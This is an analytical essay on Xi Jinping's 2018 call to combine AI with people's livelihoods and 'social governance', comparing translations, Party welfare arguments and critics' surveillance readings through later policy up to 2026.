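# Xi Jinping's 2018 call to combine AI with people's livelihoods and "social governance"

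## What Xi said in October 2018 and how to quote it

On 31 October 2018 Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, spoke to the Party's top leaders about artificial intelligence (AI). He spoke mostly about research and industry, but towards the end he called for combining AI with improving people's livelihoods (民生, *minsheng*), the Party's term for the material conditions of ordinary life, such as schooling, health care, housing and care for the elderly. He then called for combining it with "social governance" (社会治理, *shehui zhili*), the Party's term for running society and keeping it orderly, which covers public services, dispute settlement and policing. Chinese officials and Party scholars present the remark as a welfare policy, while critics read "social governance" as endorsing AI-enabled surveillance. English-language news reports mostly cut the short passage on which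 both readings depend.

### The study session and its readout

The Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body, had twenty-five members in 2018. The Center for Strategic Translation, which translates and explains Party texts, describes it as a bridge between the smaller Standing Committee above it and the rest of the Party. The Politburo holds study sessions as well as ordinary meetings. At a study session, an outside expert lectures the members on one subject, and then Xi speaks. China Policy Institute's *Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, a 2007 briefing by the scholar Yiyi Lu, dates the first session to 26 December 2002, soon after Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao took office. The practice continues, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, records the current Politburo's 27th session, on defence, on 30 July 2026.

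The Party prepares these sessions carefully. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, a session lasts about two hours and can have up to three rehearsals. One professor who lectured in 2013 said his lecture took more than three months to prepare.

The lecturer in October 2018 was Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University. He also sat on the committee that advised on carrying out the 2017 AI plan, the national strategy issued by China's cabinet, the State Council. According to the one sentence about his lecture in the public record, he explained the subject and offered opinions and suggestions. That sentence doesn't show which of Xi's points, if any, came from Gao.

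The public record of the session is the readout, a summary by the official news agency Xinhua that reports Xi's remarks mostly in indirect speech. It is not a transcript. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists hosted at Stanford University, calls Xinhua's reports the most extensive public accounts of both this session and the Politburo's second AI session, in April 2025. There is some evidence of what Xinhua left out in 2018. 市科技系统主题教育领导小组办公室's *习近平关于科技创新重要论述摘编* (2023), a collection of Xi's remarks on science and technology that a municipal Party study office compiled for its officials, includes several passages from the same speech that are missing from the readout. In them, Xi calls AI a double-edged sword that may change the structure of employment and infringe personal privacy, cites the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that powerful AI could be the best or the worst thing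 for humanity, and describes Chinese research on AI safety as relatively weak. The readout doesn't mention privacy, so a writer relying on it alone could wrongly conclude that Xi ignored the subject. On livelihoods and social governance, however, the collection has only the sentences that are in the readout.

Officials still treat a readout as guidance to act on. Study topics signal priorities to officials across the country, according to the Center for Strategic Translation, and Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) describes Politburo meetings and study sessions as settling the Party line, which is then passed down through policy. Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* reports that senior ministry officials study the speeches that bear on their work, and that two agencies cited Xi's October 2019 study-session speech on blockchain in guidance they issued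 in June 2021. After the April 2025 session on AI, provincial leaders quickly and publicly declared their alignment, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*. The Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) put that session's readout third on its May list of required political study for staff and students.

The same list includes an article by Gao Wen as optional reading. Gao published it in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, in February 2025, and the technology site Laoyaoba reposted it. More than six years after his lecture, Gao was still repeating the 2018 readout's phrases about keeping core technology in China's own hands, now presenting them as tasks for the country.

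The 2018 readout is not a law or a plan, and it names no agency, budget or deadline. The East Asian Institute's *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), by Lance Gore, argues that under Xi the sessions have become more a venue for policy signalling, or even "political charade", than for learning. ChinaTalk similarly says that they usually broadcast views the leader already holds and seldom introduce new policy. The readout is therefore good evidence of what Xi wanted officials to attend to, but not of what any ministry then did.

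### The passage in order

The fullest English version is DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), published five days after the session. The line comes in the last long paragraph of Xi's remarks, after the paragraphs on research and on industry.

Xi starts with livelihoods. He wants AI used in people's daily work, study and life, and tells officials to focus on the most pressing problems in this area. He then lists seven fields: education, medical care and public health, sport, housing, transport, help for disabled and elderly people, and domestic services.

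Xi turns to social governance in a new sentence, whose contents are more mixed. He asks for AI systems suited to government services and decision-making. He asks officials to pool the information that government departments hold and to predict accurately what the public needs. He then calls for smart cities, which use networked data to run transport, utilities and services. He also calls for the "deep application" of AI in 公共安全 (*gonggong anquan*), which translators translate as either public security or public safety. The sentence ends with ecological uses and a general call to raise the level of public services and social governance with AI. It does not mention cameras, facial recognition or the police.

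Xi then says officials must analyse and guard against the potential dangers of AI, protect the people's interests and national security, and keep the technology secure, reliable and controllable. He calls for research on the legal, ethical and social problems of AI, and for laws, institutions and ethical norms to match. These safeguards concern AI development in general, and in the readout Xi attaches no separate condition to the government uses he has just listed. At the end of the paragraph, he instructs "leading cadres at all levels" (officials in positions of authority) to study the technology, coordinate their work and increase policy support.

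The sentences on livelihoods and social governance make up about 170 of the roughly 1,250 words in DigiChina's translation, or around one-seventh. The governance sentence has about seventy words, a dozen of which concern public security. The two paragraphs on research, talent and industry fill nearly half the text. It would therefore be wrong to present the session as mainly about welfare or mainly about control.

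Some of the passage is also formulaic. The 2023 collection includes Xi's remarks on blockchain from October 2019, which follow much the same order: core technology, industry, a list of livelihood fields that again includes education, health care and elderly care, then smart cities and government data. Xi's study-session remarks on a new technology therefore seem likely to include an appeal to livelihoods. However, the blockchain excerpts do not mention social governance or public security by name. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that the 2018 sentence on governance was less formulaic than the livelihoods sentence before it.

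### The Chinese wording and its translations

A shortened Chinese version of the line circulates as a quotation: 人工智能同保障和改善民生、社会治理结合, roughly "AI combined with safeguarding and improving livelihoods, social governance". This is not the readout's wording. The *People's Daily* printed the readout on 1 November 2018, and Yang, in *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略*, a 2024 article by a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, quotes that printing. It has two separate statements:

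- 要加强人工智能同保障和改善民生的结合
- 要加强人工智能同社会治理的结合

In the readout, the rest of the livelihoods sentence and the whole list of seven fields come between the two phrases. The short form, 保障和改善民生、社会治理, removes that material and makes the grammar ambiguous. A reader can take social governance as a second object of "safeguarding and improving", as if it were part of people's welfare. In the readout, social governance is a separate item that officials should combine with AI. The short form is not good evidence that Xi treated governance as part of welfare, because the shortening itself can create that impression.

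An accurate quotation can still mislead by what it leaves out. Yang quotes the opening of the governance sentence and then skips to its clause on public security, omitting government decision-making, the pooling of data, the prediction of public needs and smart cities. Every word Yang quotes is in the *People's Daily* text, but a reader who relied on the article would not know that Xi had asked for those things.

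DigiChina's English translation suggests a contrast between the two statements that the Chinese does not support. It translates the first as "strengthen the integration of AI with safeguarding and improving the people's livelihoods" and the second as "strengthen the combination of AI with social governance". In Chinese, both use the verb 加强, "strengthen", and the key noun 结合 (*jiehe*), the ordinary word for combining or linking two things. Each translation is fair on its own, but "integration" sounds closer and more thorough than "combination", so a reader could conclude from the English alone that Xi wanted AI built into welfare but only applied to governance.

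The same translation also uses "integration" for two other Chinese terms, which adds to the confusion. Xi uses 融合 (*ronghe*), closer to "fusion", for AI and the economy, and 整合 (*zhenghe*), "consolidation", for government information. If the choice of noun matters at all, he uses the strongest one, 融合, for industry. A writer comparing the two statements in English should use one word for 结合 in both, preferably "combination", and say that the translation is adapted.

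### What the first English reports kept

English-language reports of the speech in the first days of November 2018 differed widely. *Develop and control*, in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, directly quoted Xi's call to "enhance the combination of AI and social governance". It also reported that he had named public security as one field for using AI "in depth". It left out livelihoods and the sentences on risk, law and ethics.

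Xinhua's English report did nearly the reverse. It survives in a repost on a regional news portal, 东北网's *Xi stresses boosting healthy development of new-generation AI* (2018). In it, Xi calls for combining AI with "improving living standards", a narrower phrase than "livelihoods", followed by the list of fields from education to housekeeping. The report keeps the passages on risk, law and ethics but omits the whole sentence on governance, which covered government decision-making, prediction, smart cities and public security.

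The other two state outlets dropped both halves. *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (Cao, 2018), in the official newspaper *China Daily*, covered growth, core technology and talent. *President Xi demands 'all-round efforts' for improving AI innovation capability* (2018), from CGTN, the state broadcaster's international arm, covered much the same ground. Neither article includes the warnings about risk.

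There is little evidence that Xinhua was trying to hide the sentence it cut, which critics later seized on. Xinhua published the full sentence in Chinese on the day of the session, and *China Daily* and CGTN also omitted the welfare passage, which nobody had a motive to hide. DigiChina noted at the time that official media often give much less detail in English than in Chinese. Specialists outside China also focused on the technology race. In *Politburo signals more support for economy*, Bishop (2018) introduced the session to newsletter subscribers on the day it took place as a bid for self-reliance and the "commanding heights" of AI. A weekly digest of Party news by Gitter, Bowie and Callan (2018) quoted only passages on planning, competition and core technology.

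So none of these news reports can settle an argument about the line. Someone who had read only Xinhua's English report could honestly say that Xi spoke of AI for welfare and never mentioned governance, while a reader of the *South China Morning Post* could just as honestly say the opposite.

### A rule for citing the line

A quotation in Chinese should cite Xinhua's readout of 31 October 2018 or the *People's Daily* printing of 1 November. A quotation in English should cite DigiChina's translation of 5 November and identify it as a translation. Xi made the remarks on 31 October, whichever source is cited. The line should be attributed to Xi, as reported by Xinhua, and not to Gao Wen or to a Politburo decision.

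Xi spoke at the ninth study session of the Politburo of the 19th Central Committee. Citing the session in full distinguishes it from the previous Politburo's ninth session, held on 30 September 2013 and also about innovation, and from the April 2025 session, which was also about AI but produced a different text.

A writer can safely write that, according to Xinhua's readout, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session on 31 October 2018 that China must "strengthen the combination of AI with social governance", just after he called for combining AI with people's livelihoods. The quoted words are a translator's English for Xinhua's summary, and "according to Xinhua's readout" makes that clear. Quotation marks should not go around the condensed Chinese phrase, an English sentence that joins the two statements, or any wording presented as a record of what Xi said aloud.

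## How to read the official welfare argument

The welfare reading of the 2018 line starts from the Party's claim that AI exists to serve the people, so officials should use it first on the problems that make daily life hardest, such as a shortage of doctors in the countryside. By the same reasoning, people depend on the state for permits, benefits, flood warnings and safe streets, and providing these faster and more accurately improves their lives much as a better clinic would. On this view, AI for social governance needs no separate defence, because good government is a public good. The 2018 readout gives this argument some support, since its sentence on governance covers public services as well as public security.

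### How Party scholars develop the argument

Yang, the Shanghai professor whose 2024 article abridges that sentence, gives the most developed version of the argument. Yang sorts Xi's remarks on AI into four doctrines, on strategic opportunity, technological empowerment, ethical norms and the protection of livelihoods, and treats the first three as means to the fourth. The reasoning draws on Marx's idea of alienation, in which workers' own labour and its products become a power over them. Yang argues that whether AI has this effect depends on the society that uses it. In Yang's account, owners in a society ruled by capital pursue the largest profit, use data and algorithms to control workers closely, and widen the gap between rich and poor. Yang holds that the people's interests rule in China, and that AI there takes over dull and repetitive work and leaves people more time for what they enjoy.

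Yang then treats public security as part of the livelihoods doctrine. Yang argues that Xi pays special attention to the most pressing problems in people's livelihoods, and as proof quotes the 2018 sentences on social governance and on AI in public security. In the readout, however, the words about pressing problems appear in the livelihoods sentence, where they introduce the list of welfare fields. Yang has moved them next to the governance sentence. The article is good evidence of how one Party scholar classifies public security, but it doesn't show that Xi classified it the same way.

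In the practical part of the article, Yang wants AI to strengthen people's sense of security as well as their happiness. Yang's proposals include "grid governance", in which local governments divide neighbourhoods into small cells and assign staff to each, and early-warning systems that simulate how public-safety incidents and natural disasters will unfold. The stated aim is to save lives. Yang doesn't discuss what data on residents such systems would need.

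Li Mi's *人工智能的民生伦理审视* (2021) had already drawn a similar contrast in moral terms. Li teaches Marxism at a Beijing university and wrote the article for a funded project on Xi's statements about livelihoods. Li argues that under capitalism AI does "evil" (恶) to people's livelihoods by turning machines against workers, cheapening labour until people lose their jobs, and threatening to displace humans as masters of their own world. Li says AI can also do "good" (善) by raising output, undermining capitalist relations of production and freeing people's time, and that Chinese socialism is the system that can secure that good.

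The argument is weakest on employment. Li accepts that AI will cause structural unemployment in China too, but treats it as a reason for economic restructuring and says the Chinese system is ready for it. Li therefore treats job losses as an evil under capitalism but as a prompt for reform in China, and offers no Chinese employment figures to justify the difference. This contrast between the two systems is common in the literature. Zhao Le and Mi Huaquan (2025), in *人类智能文明新形态*, accept that capitalist countries have a head start in AI but argue that socialism gives an AI-based civilisation more room to grow.

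Gao Wen, who gave the 2018 lecture, makes a less theoretical case. His 2025 *People's Daily* article, *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI an effective lever for people's well-being. He mentions systems that help doctors diagnose disease, teaching fitted to each pupil, traffic control that eases congestion, and care for the elderly. This passage comes third, after his arguments from national strength and economic growth, and doesn't mention policing.

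Lu Weihong and Zhang Tianjing (2026), in *中国式现代化视域下人工智能发展的价值旨归*, use yet another arrangement, putting livelihoods and social governance under separate headings, though both serve a "people-centred" purpose. Under governance they quote Xi on smart cities and public security, but their examples are a Hangzhou channel that collects residents' opinions and a DeepSeek-based assistant that a Beijing district adopted in 2025 to speed up approvals. They give no example of police using AI. Party scholars agree that AI should serve the people, but they don't agree that public security belongs under livelihoods, so that classification is better attributed to Yang than to "the Party".

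### The risks these authors admit

All of this literature acknowledges that AI can cause harm. Lu and Zhang write that AI is putting some traditional jobs at risk, and that algorithmic bias and new forms of employment are widening income gaps between industries and between workers of different skill levels. They warn that a digital divide could become a divide in people's livelihoods. Tang Xiuhua and Yang Yan (2026, *人工智能时代人的解放的历史机遇、现实挑战与实践路径*) go further and find that AI is producing new forms of alienated labour and sharper social division. They still propose a socialist remedy of fairer distribution and development that puts people first.

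On privacy, Yang warns that weak ethical rules could lead to a crisis, and calls for clearer legal duties for platforms and closer supervision of how developers build and use AI. Yang blames the logic of capital, platform companies and "hostile forces". Li comes closer to addressing the state's own conduct, warning that governments may rely so heavily on data and computing power that algorithms displace people from the leading role in governing. Li calls this "algorithmic hegemony" (算法霸权) and asks officials to deal with it, but doesn't say how.

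These admissions undercut the simplest version of the welfare argument, in which Party rule by itself makes AI benign. But Yang, Li, Lu and Zhang do not consider that a Chinese official might deliberately use AI against residents, which is what worries critics most.

### What happened to the pairing in later policy

Yang calls concern for livelihoods a main thread in Xi's remarks on AI. The Politburo next held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, and Xinhua's readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), mentions neither livelihoods nor social governance. According to the readout, Xi spoke about basic research, chips and software, industry, data, talent, risk and international cooperation. The closest it comes to discussing welfare is Xi's wish that AI develop in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction". It uses "governance" to mean rules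 for AI, not governing society with AI.

The specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* discussed the session's emphasis on adoption, self-reliance and risk, and one of them, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, thought the message was notably consistent with earlier ones. None remarked on the absence of people's livelihoods and social governance. The omission is weak evidence of a change of mind, because the set topic was the development and supervision of AI, and the cabinet took up both themes again four months later. But it is evidence against any defender or critic who treats either theme as a fixed part of Xi's message on AI.

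The cabinet's document is the AI Plus opinions, which it released on 26 August 2025. In the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), livelihoods and governance are two of six fields, alongside science, industry, consumption and global cooperation. The part on livelihoods and well-being has three headings:

- **Work:** officials should use AI to create jobs, expand training, assess the risk that AI poses to employment, and steer resources towards fields likely to create work.
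- **Learning:** schools should bring AI into all teaching, with AI study partners and virtual teachers, to fit lessons to each pupil and make education fairer.
- **Daily life:** the list covers health assistants for everyone, help with diagnosis and health insurance, cultural production, companionship, fitness, housing, and care for children, the elderly and disabled people.

This part does not cover policing. It also leaves out transport and domestic services, which were on Xi's 2018 list, because the State Council moved them to the part on consumption.

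The governance part covers social governance, then safety and security, and finally ecology. Social governance here means upgrading city infrastructure, extending AI services to villages, running social experiments with AI, identifying what people need from government, and supervising public tenders. The separate item on safety and security calls for AI in workplace safety, disaster relief, early warning of threats to public safety, and managing public order, and for better enforcement, command, rescue and "mobilization of society". Officials are also to use AI to maintain and "shape" national security, and to identify information precisely and handle risks in real time online.

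In the safety item, the English version from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses "public security" for two different Chinese terms. The first is 公共安全, the broad term from 2018. The second is 社会治安, public order, which is chiefly police work. The 2025 document therefore refers to policing more directly than the 2018 readout does, and does so outside the livelihoods part.

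The State Council wants AI's role in public governance to be "significantly enhanced" by 2027, but its only target for livelihoods that year is the general one of integrating AI into all six fields. It asks officials to introduce AI into government services in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way, but uses no similar phrase for public order. A later section covers opaque models, false outputs and algorithmic discrimination, but the word for privacy (隐私) does not appear in the document.

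The Party's Central Committee has since put livelihoods and social governance back in the same sentence. Its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for AI in industry, culture, "public well-being initiatives, and social governance", as quoted in English in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *Why Should the “AI Plus” Initiative Be Fully Implemented?* (2025). *数字政府2.0* (2026), a slide deck by the vendor Alibaba Cloud (阿里云), gives the Chinese wording as 加强人工智能同产业发展、文化建设、民生保障、社会治理相结合. This closely resembles the shortened quotation that circulates as Xi's 2018 line, so writers should take care not to confuse their dates.

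Follow-up plans have begun to appear. CSET's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026) translates a plan, published in April 2026, to carry out the learning part of the AI Plus opinions. In 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the Chongqing city government aims to rank among the national leaders by 2035 in using digital technology and AI for government and livelihood services. Both plans show officials treating welfare as work to be done and not only as a slogan, but neither is evidence of results.

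Xi again didn't pair livelihoods with social governance when he addressed an international audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance* (2026), he mentions livelihoods once, when he says that smart devices in countless homes benefit people's lives. He doesn't mention social governance, and his four proposals concern openness, risk, respect between civilisations and global rules. The closest he comes to public safety is an offer to help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system.

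The English translations of the speech and the AI Plus opinions both use "people-centered", but for different Chinese phrases. Xi's "people-centered approach" in the speech is 以人为本, roughly "putting human beings first". The AI Plus opinions use 以人民为中心, the Party's own formula about serving "the people". A reader of the English could still take the speech as a restatement of the welfare doctrine. The speech is therefore poor evidence for the domestic doctrine, whichever way a writer wants to use it.

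### Policing under a welfare heading

Critics object that classifying policing under welfare, as Yang does, can't show that the policing is benign. The same early-warning system might help rescuers reach a flooded village or help police stop a protest, and the welfare heading would cover both uses. Yang's theory makes the problem worse. If AI serves the people because of the system that owns it, no misuse could count as evidence that it doesn't.

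Defenders can reply that every state counts safety as a public service. Governments pay for police and fire brigades out of the same budgets as schools, and fear of crime makes people worse off. The safety item in the AI Plus opinions partly supports this reply. Much of it concerns factory accidents, disasters and rescue, so a critic can't infer repression from the heading either.

The welfare doctrine is not enough to show that a particular police use of AI benefits the people under surveillance. That depends on what the police may collect, whom they target, and whether someone they wrong can complain and win. Neither the doctrine nor the AI Plus opinions contain answers to these questions, so any limits would have to come from other Chinese law and from how officials apply it. A defender of the welfare reading would do better to separate livelihoods from public order, as the State Council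 does, and to argue for each security use on its own record.

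## How to read "social governance" and the charge of surveillance

Whether it is fair to say that Xi endorsed surveillance in 2018 depends largely on what the Party means by "social governance". In English the phrase sounds like ordinary administration, which describes much of what Xi listed under it. Critics say it is a newer name for an older programme of political control.

### From "social management" to "social governance"

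The older term is "social management" (社会管理, *shehui guanli*). *Managing the State* (Hoffman 2017) traces it to the founding of the People's Republic in 1949 and finds it increasingly prominent in leaders' speeches from the late 1990s. In March 2011 the government made social management a key objective of the new five-year plan. Officials were to deal with problems at their source, manage them as they developed and respond to emergencies, under the Party's leadership.

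After Xi became Party leader in late 2012, "social governance" largely replaced the earlier term "social management". The Central Committee devoted a part of its Third Plenum reform decision, in November 2013, to "innovating the social governance system" (创新社会治理体制). *Seeking a Panacea* (Kania 2017) reports that Xi's address to the Party Congress in October 2017 included a call for the "intelligentization" (智能化) of social governance. When Xi asked the Politburo a year later to combine AI with social governance, he was repeating that goal. The idea predates his leadership. *Programming China* (Hoffman 2017), a doctoral thesis, quotes Jiang Zemin, then Party leader, calling in 1995 for economic and social management to become automated and "intelligent".

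The clearest change from "management" to "governance" is in who is supposed to take part. "Governance" leaves room for residents, companies and voluntary groups, whereas "management" suggests officials acting on society. In Xinhua's Chinese readout of a February 2025 Politburo study session on public order, Xi calls for a "community" of social governance in which everyone has a responsibility, fulfils it and shares the benefits.

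Hoffman doubts that much else changed. She thinks the two terms mean the same thing in practice, and that the switch had more to do with political power and making the process work than with a new idea. Officials kept using the old term. In September 2017 Meng Jianzhu, then head of the Party commission that oversees law enforcement, promised that AI would improve "social management", in the English version that Kania quotes.

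Wider participation is also compatible with control. At the February 2025 session, Xi praised the "Fengqiao experience", a model for settling disputes locally, and asked officials to use modern technology to make social governance more effective. The Takshashila Institution describes the Fengqiao model as grassroots surveillance and correction through neighbourhood committees. A resident who takes part in social governance may be helping to settle a quarrel over a parking space or reporting on a neighbour. The change in wording is therefore poor evidence that the Party gave up its earlier aims.

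### Hoffman's argument

Hoffman gives the fullest case for reading the term as political control. She starts from the Party's main aim of staying in power. The Party calls the condition it wants "state security" (国家安全). This includes defence against foreign threats, but Hoffman argues that keeping the Party itself in line and keeping society in order are more important parts of it. Leaders pursue both through social management. They shape how people behave, manage problems as they arise and respond to trouble, preferably before it becomes a crisis.

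The process has to do useful things to succeed. Hoffman lists allocating public resources and limiting the harm from disasters among its tasks, alongside stopping dissent. She holds that co-option and coercion operate together. Electronic payment, for example, attracts people because it is convenient, while the same kinds of technology send information to the government and give people a reason to censor themselves online.

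The next step concerns automation. Party theorists had long doubted that officials could run a society by hand, and a 1984 report that Hoffman quotes recommended data, systems analysis and decision modelling instead. She treats several later projects as attempts to carry this out:

- Grid management, which began as a form of policing in cities such as Shanghai in 2001 and 2002.
- The Golden Shield, a network joining police bureaus, which let them link hotel and travel registrations to their own databases.
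- The social credit system, a set of schemes for rating and influencing conduct.

AI would make all of these work better. On Hoffman's account, a technology that improves social governance therefore strengthens the Party's hold on power, even when it also improves a service.

Unlike the welfare reading, Hoffman's theory explains why Xi put government services, pooled data and public security in one sentence. But if a better clinic counts as co-option, no use of AI could count against the theory, just as no misuse could count against Yang's claim that AI under socialism serves the people. Hoffman also describes an ambition more than a finished system, and she names rivalry inside the Party and poor cooperation between security agencies as obstacles. She completed both works in 2017, so she was interpreting the term "social governance", not Xi's 2018 remark.

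### The 2017 AI plan

The best textual evidence for Hoffman's reading comes from the 2017 AI plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the passage on AI's social benefits first discusses an ageing population and better education, medical care and pensions. The State Council then turns to forecasting and early warning, saying AI can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and play an "irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability". It presents all this as a way to raise the level of social governance.

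The passage does not mention protest, but "stability" has a settled meaning in Chinese politics. China Media Project, which studies Party language, describes "stability maintenance" (维稳) as a policy covering policing, surveillance of society and the handling of protests. Critics can point to the passage's own wording, because a government that wants early notice of changes in group psychology for the sake of stability wants to know about discontent before people act on it.

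The plan's list of tasks is more mixed. Under social governance, the State Council covers government services, courts, cities, transport and environmental protection. It puts policing under a separate heading, public safety, where it calls for video analysis, biometric identification (recognising people by their faces or other bodily features) and "intelligent security and police products". It wants AI for criminal investigation, counter-terrorism and the management of residential communities. The same paragraph also covers food safety, earthquakes and floods.

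Xi's 2018 sentence closely follows this list, from government services and data to smart cities. His clause on the "deep application" of AI in public safety (公共安全) closely matches the opening of the plan's public-safety paragraph. He changed the arrangement by bringing public safety into the sentence on social governance.

So officials who wanted to know what Xi's clause covered could turn to a national plan that listed video analysis and biometrics, along with food inspection and flood warnings. That plan supports the critics' argument better than the phrase "social governance" alone. The argument doesn't extend to the plan's words about group psychology, which have no counterpart in the 2018 readout. A writer should attribute those words to the State Council, not Xi.

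### Public security or public safety

DigiChina translated 公共安全 as "public safety" in that paragraph of the 2017 plan and as "public security" in its version of the 2018 readout. Neither choice is a mistake, but each can mislead. China's national police force answers to the Ministry of Public Security, so an English reader who sees "AI in the field of public security" will probably think of the police, even though the ministry's Chinese name uses a different word, 公安 (*gong'an*). "Public safety" suggests ambulances and building inspections and makes the police easy to forget.

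The February 2025 session shows how broad the Chinese term 公共安全 is. The Takshashila Institution reports that Xi called for a better "public security system" and, in the same passage, for work on disaster relief, industrial accidents, food and drugs, and the security of networks and AI. CSIS uses "public safety" for the same session, but its summary includes larger community-based security forces, so the milder translation still covers policing. Xinhua's Chinese readout lists public order (社会治安) separately from 公共安全, as did the State Council's AI Plus opinions six months later.

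The safest English wording is "public safety (公共安全), a field that includes policing". "Xi called for AI in policing" is narrower than what he said. A report can accurately say that he called for the deep application of AI in a field where the State Council had asked for biometric identification and police products a year earlier.

### How law-enforcement officials used the term

Seven months after Xi's speech, a senior law-enforcement official introduced a slogan for social governance by AI. On 21 May 2019 Chen Yixin, of the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which Meng had headed, announced the "Five Governances". Four were familiar ones, namely politics, law, morality and self-governance. The fifth was 智治 (*zhizhi*), literally "intelligent governing", which China Media Project translates as "AI governance", here meaning the use of AI to govern people rather than the regulation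 of AI.

Chen told local officials to make 智治 ("smart governance") part of how they ran their cities, to modernise social governance. He said the work would rely on infrastructure such as Sharp Eyes (雪亮工程), a project to link video surveillance into a national network. He also compared AI and big data to microscopes, X-ray glasses and telescopes for public security.

Chen's remarks are strong evidence of how the Party's law-enforcement commission understood social governance by AI in 2019. They are weaker evidence of what Xi meant in 2018, because an official in charge of hospitals or housing would have picked other examples. China Media Project's English translation of Chen's speech inserts "control" in square brackets after "social governance". The brackets mark the word as the translator's interpretation, so quoting the sentence without them would wrongly attribute the word to Chen.

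### Critics of the sentence and critics of the policy

It is hard to find a named critic who bases the charge of surveillance on the 2018 sentence alone. Zhang Lifan, the Beijing commentator whom the South China Morning Post interviewed for its report, talked about self-reliance. So did Bishop, who later became a prominent source for the view that another session was about surveillance.

Most critics address the wider policy. Xiao Qiang, in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, argues that big data lets officials anticipate protests and surges of opinion online, and so act before opposition forms. This is close to the 2017 plan's aim of following group psychology. *The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes AI as turning China's system of state control into a "precision instrument" for managing the population. Both works are about what the Chinese state does with technology,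 and their arguments don't depend on Xi's 2018 speech. Neither supports the claim that "critics say Xi's remark endorsed surveillance."

### The November 2025 session on governing the internet

Many recent claims about Xi, AI and control come from another Politburo study session, held on 28 November 2025. Its subject was "online ecosystem governance", the Party's term for managing what people publish and read on the internet. Shi Jianzhong, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, gave the lecture.

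CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) translates the full readout. Most of it concerns propaganda, the supervision of platforms and influencers, and a crackdown on "online chaos". In the only paragraph that mentions AI, Xi says that AI and big data bring new challenges for online governance but also "supporting conditions", and asks officials to encourage new internet technologies and put them to use. The readout does not contain the term "social governance".

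Bishop (2025) wrote in *Hong Kong fire; Politburo study session on strengthening Internet governance* that the leadership had shifted markedly and now treated AI as "a functional instrument of social control". He added that the call for applications implied faster deployment of censorship and surveillance tools. Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025) repeated the point about social control the next day. Hu (2025) went further in *Xi Jinping*, an article in the magazine *Bitter Winter*, and described a machine for "preemptive repression". In Taiwan, Wang (2025) concluded in *中共第23次集體學習「加強網絡生態治理」之分析* that the Party now treated internet security as a matter of regime security.

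Several of these readings depend on words that are not in the readout. CSIS's *At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo* prints the Chinese beside an English version, so the readings are easy to check.

| Reading | Wording of the readout |
|---|---|
| Bishop: Xi explicitly told officials to use AI to understand public opinion | Officials should get better at using the internet (网络) to understand public opinion |
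| Bishop: AI is a vital "support condition" for the regime | AI and big data offer new supporting conditions for online governance |
| Hu: AI has the explicit task of helping officials anticipate dissent | Governance should be more forward-looking; the sentence does not mention AI or dissent |
| Wang: Xi spoke of using AI and big data to make governance forward-looking, precise and systematic | Xi used these adjectives of governance, without reference to AI |

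The articles also aren't independent of one another. Semafor cites Bishop, and Hu uses several of Bishop's phrases. European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* has Xi "cutting off internet chains", but the Chinese refers to chains of interests (利益链), meaning the people who profit from harmful content. A reader who found all of these might think many analysts had reached the same conclusion separately.

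There is evidence for a more careful version of the claim. CSET's introduction to its translation concludes that Xi appears to see AI more as an enabler of the Party's control over the internet than as a threat to it. The speech's paragraph on AI supports that reading, because Xi moves straight from "supporting conditions" to putting new technology into use, and the speech is about policing what people say online. Bishop's inference about censorship tools is reasonable for the same reasons, as long as readers know it is an inference. But the session was about the internet, and it cannot show what Xi meant by "social governance" seven years earlier.

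### The replies

Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, argues that surveillance is only one part of what the Chinese state does with AI. According to Chen and Xu's summary of his work in *State, Society, and Market*, the government uses AI both to improve public services and to strengthen authoritarian control, within a broad and rather incoherent effort to adapt to digital technology. He therefore accepts much of the critics' case. But he sees a state trying many things at once, while Hoffman thinks social management ties Party policies together into one process. If Zeng is right, readers can infer little about the purpose of any particular project from the phrase "social governance".

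Chen and Xu, who teach in London and Lancaster, object that foreign scholars interpret Chinese policies that help the economy as really serving the Party's legitimacy, and new technology as really serving surveillance. When ordinary people benefit, these scholars explain it as a way to keep the public content and the Party in power. Hoffman's treatment of convenience as co-option fits this pattern well. Chen and Xu instead study the rules on online content and on protecting children from online addiction, and find that companies and social pressure shaped them along with the state.

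Chen and Xu make a good objection to inferring control from the mere fact that a policy is Chinese. The objection has less force against the charge of surveillance, because they mostly examine how China regulates digital services, not how the police use AI, and they leave politically sensitive areas for separate study. A critic could even support the charge with their observation that methods developed in less sensitive fields, such as gaming addiction, later spread to contested ones, including predictive policing.

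The government answers that order serves the public. According to Xinhua's readout of the February 2025 session, Xi said that building a safe and orderly China is for the people and relies on the people, and he told officials to protect people's lawful rights. He also told them to put political security first, which he defined as the security of state power, the political system and ideology. Xi thus accepts part of Hoffman's argument, that the Party tries to keep society orderly to protect its rule. He denies that this sets the Party against the public, and neither his definition of social governance nor hers can settle whether he is right.

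## How to test the two readings against what was built

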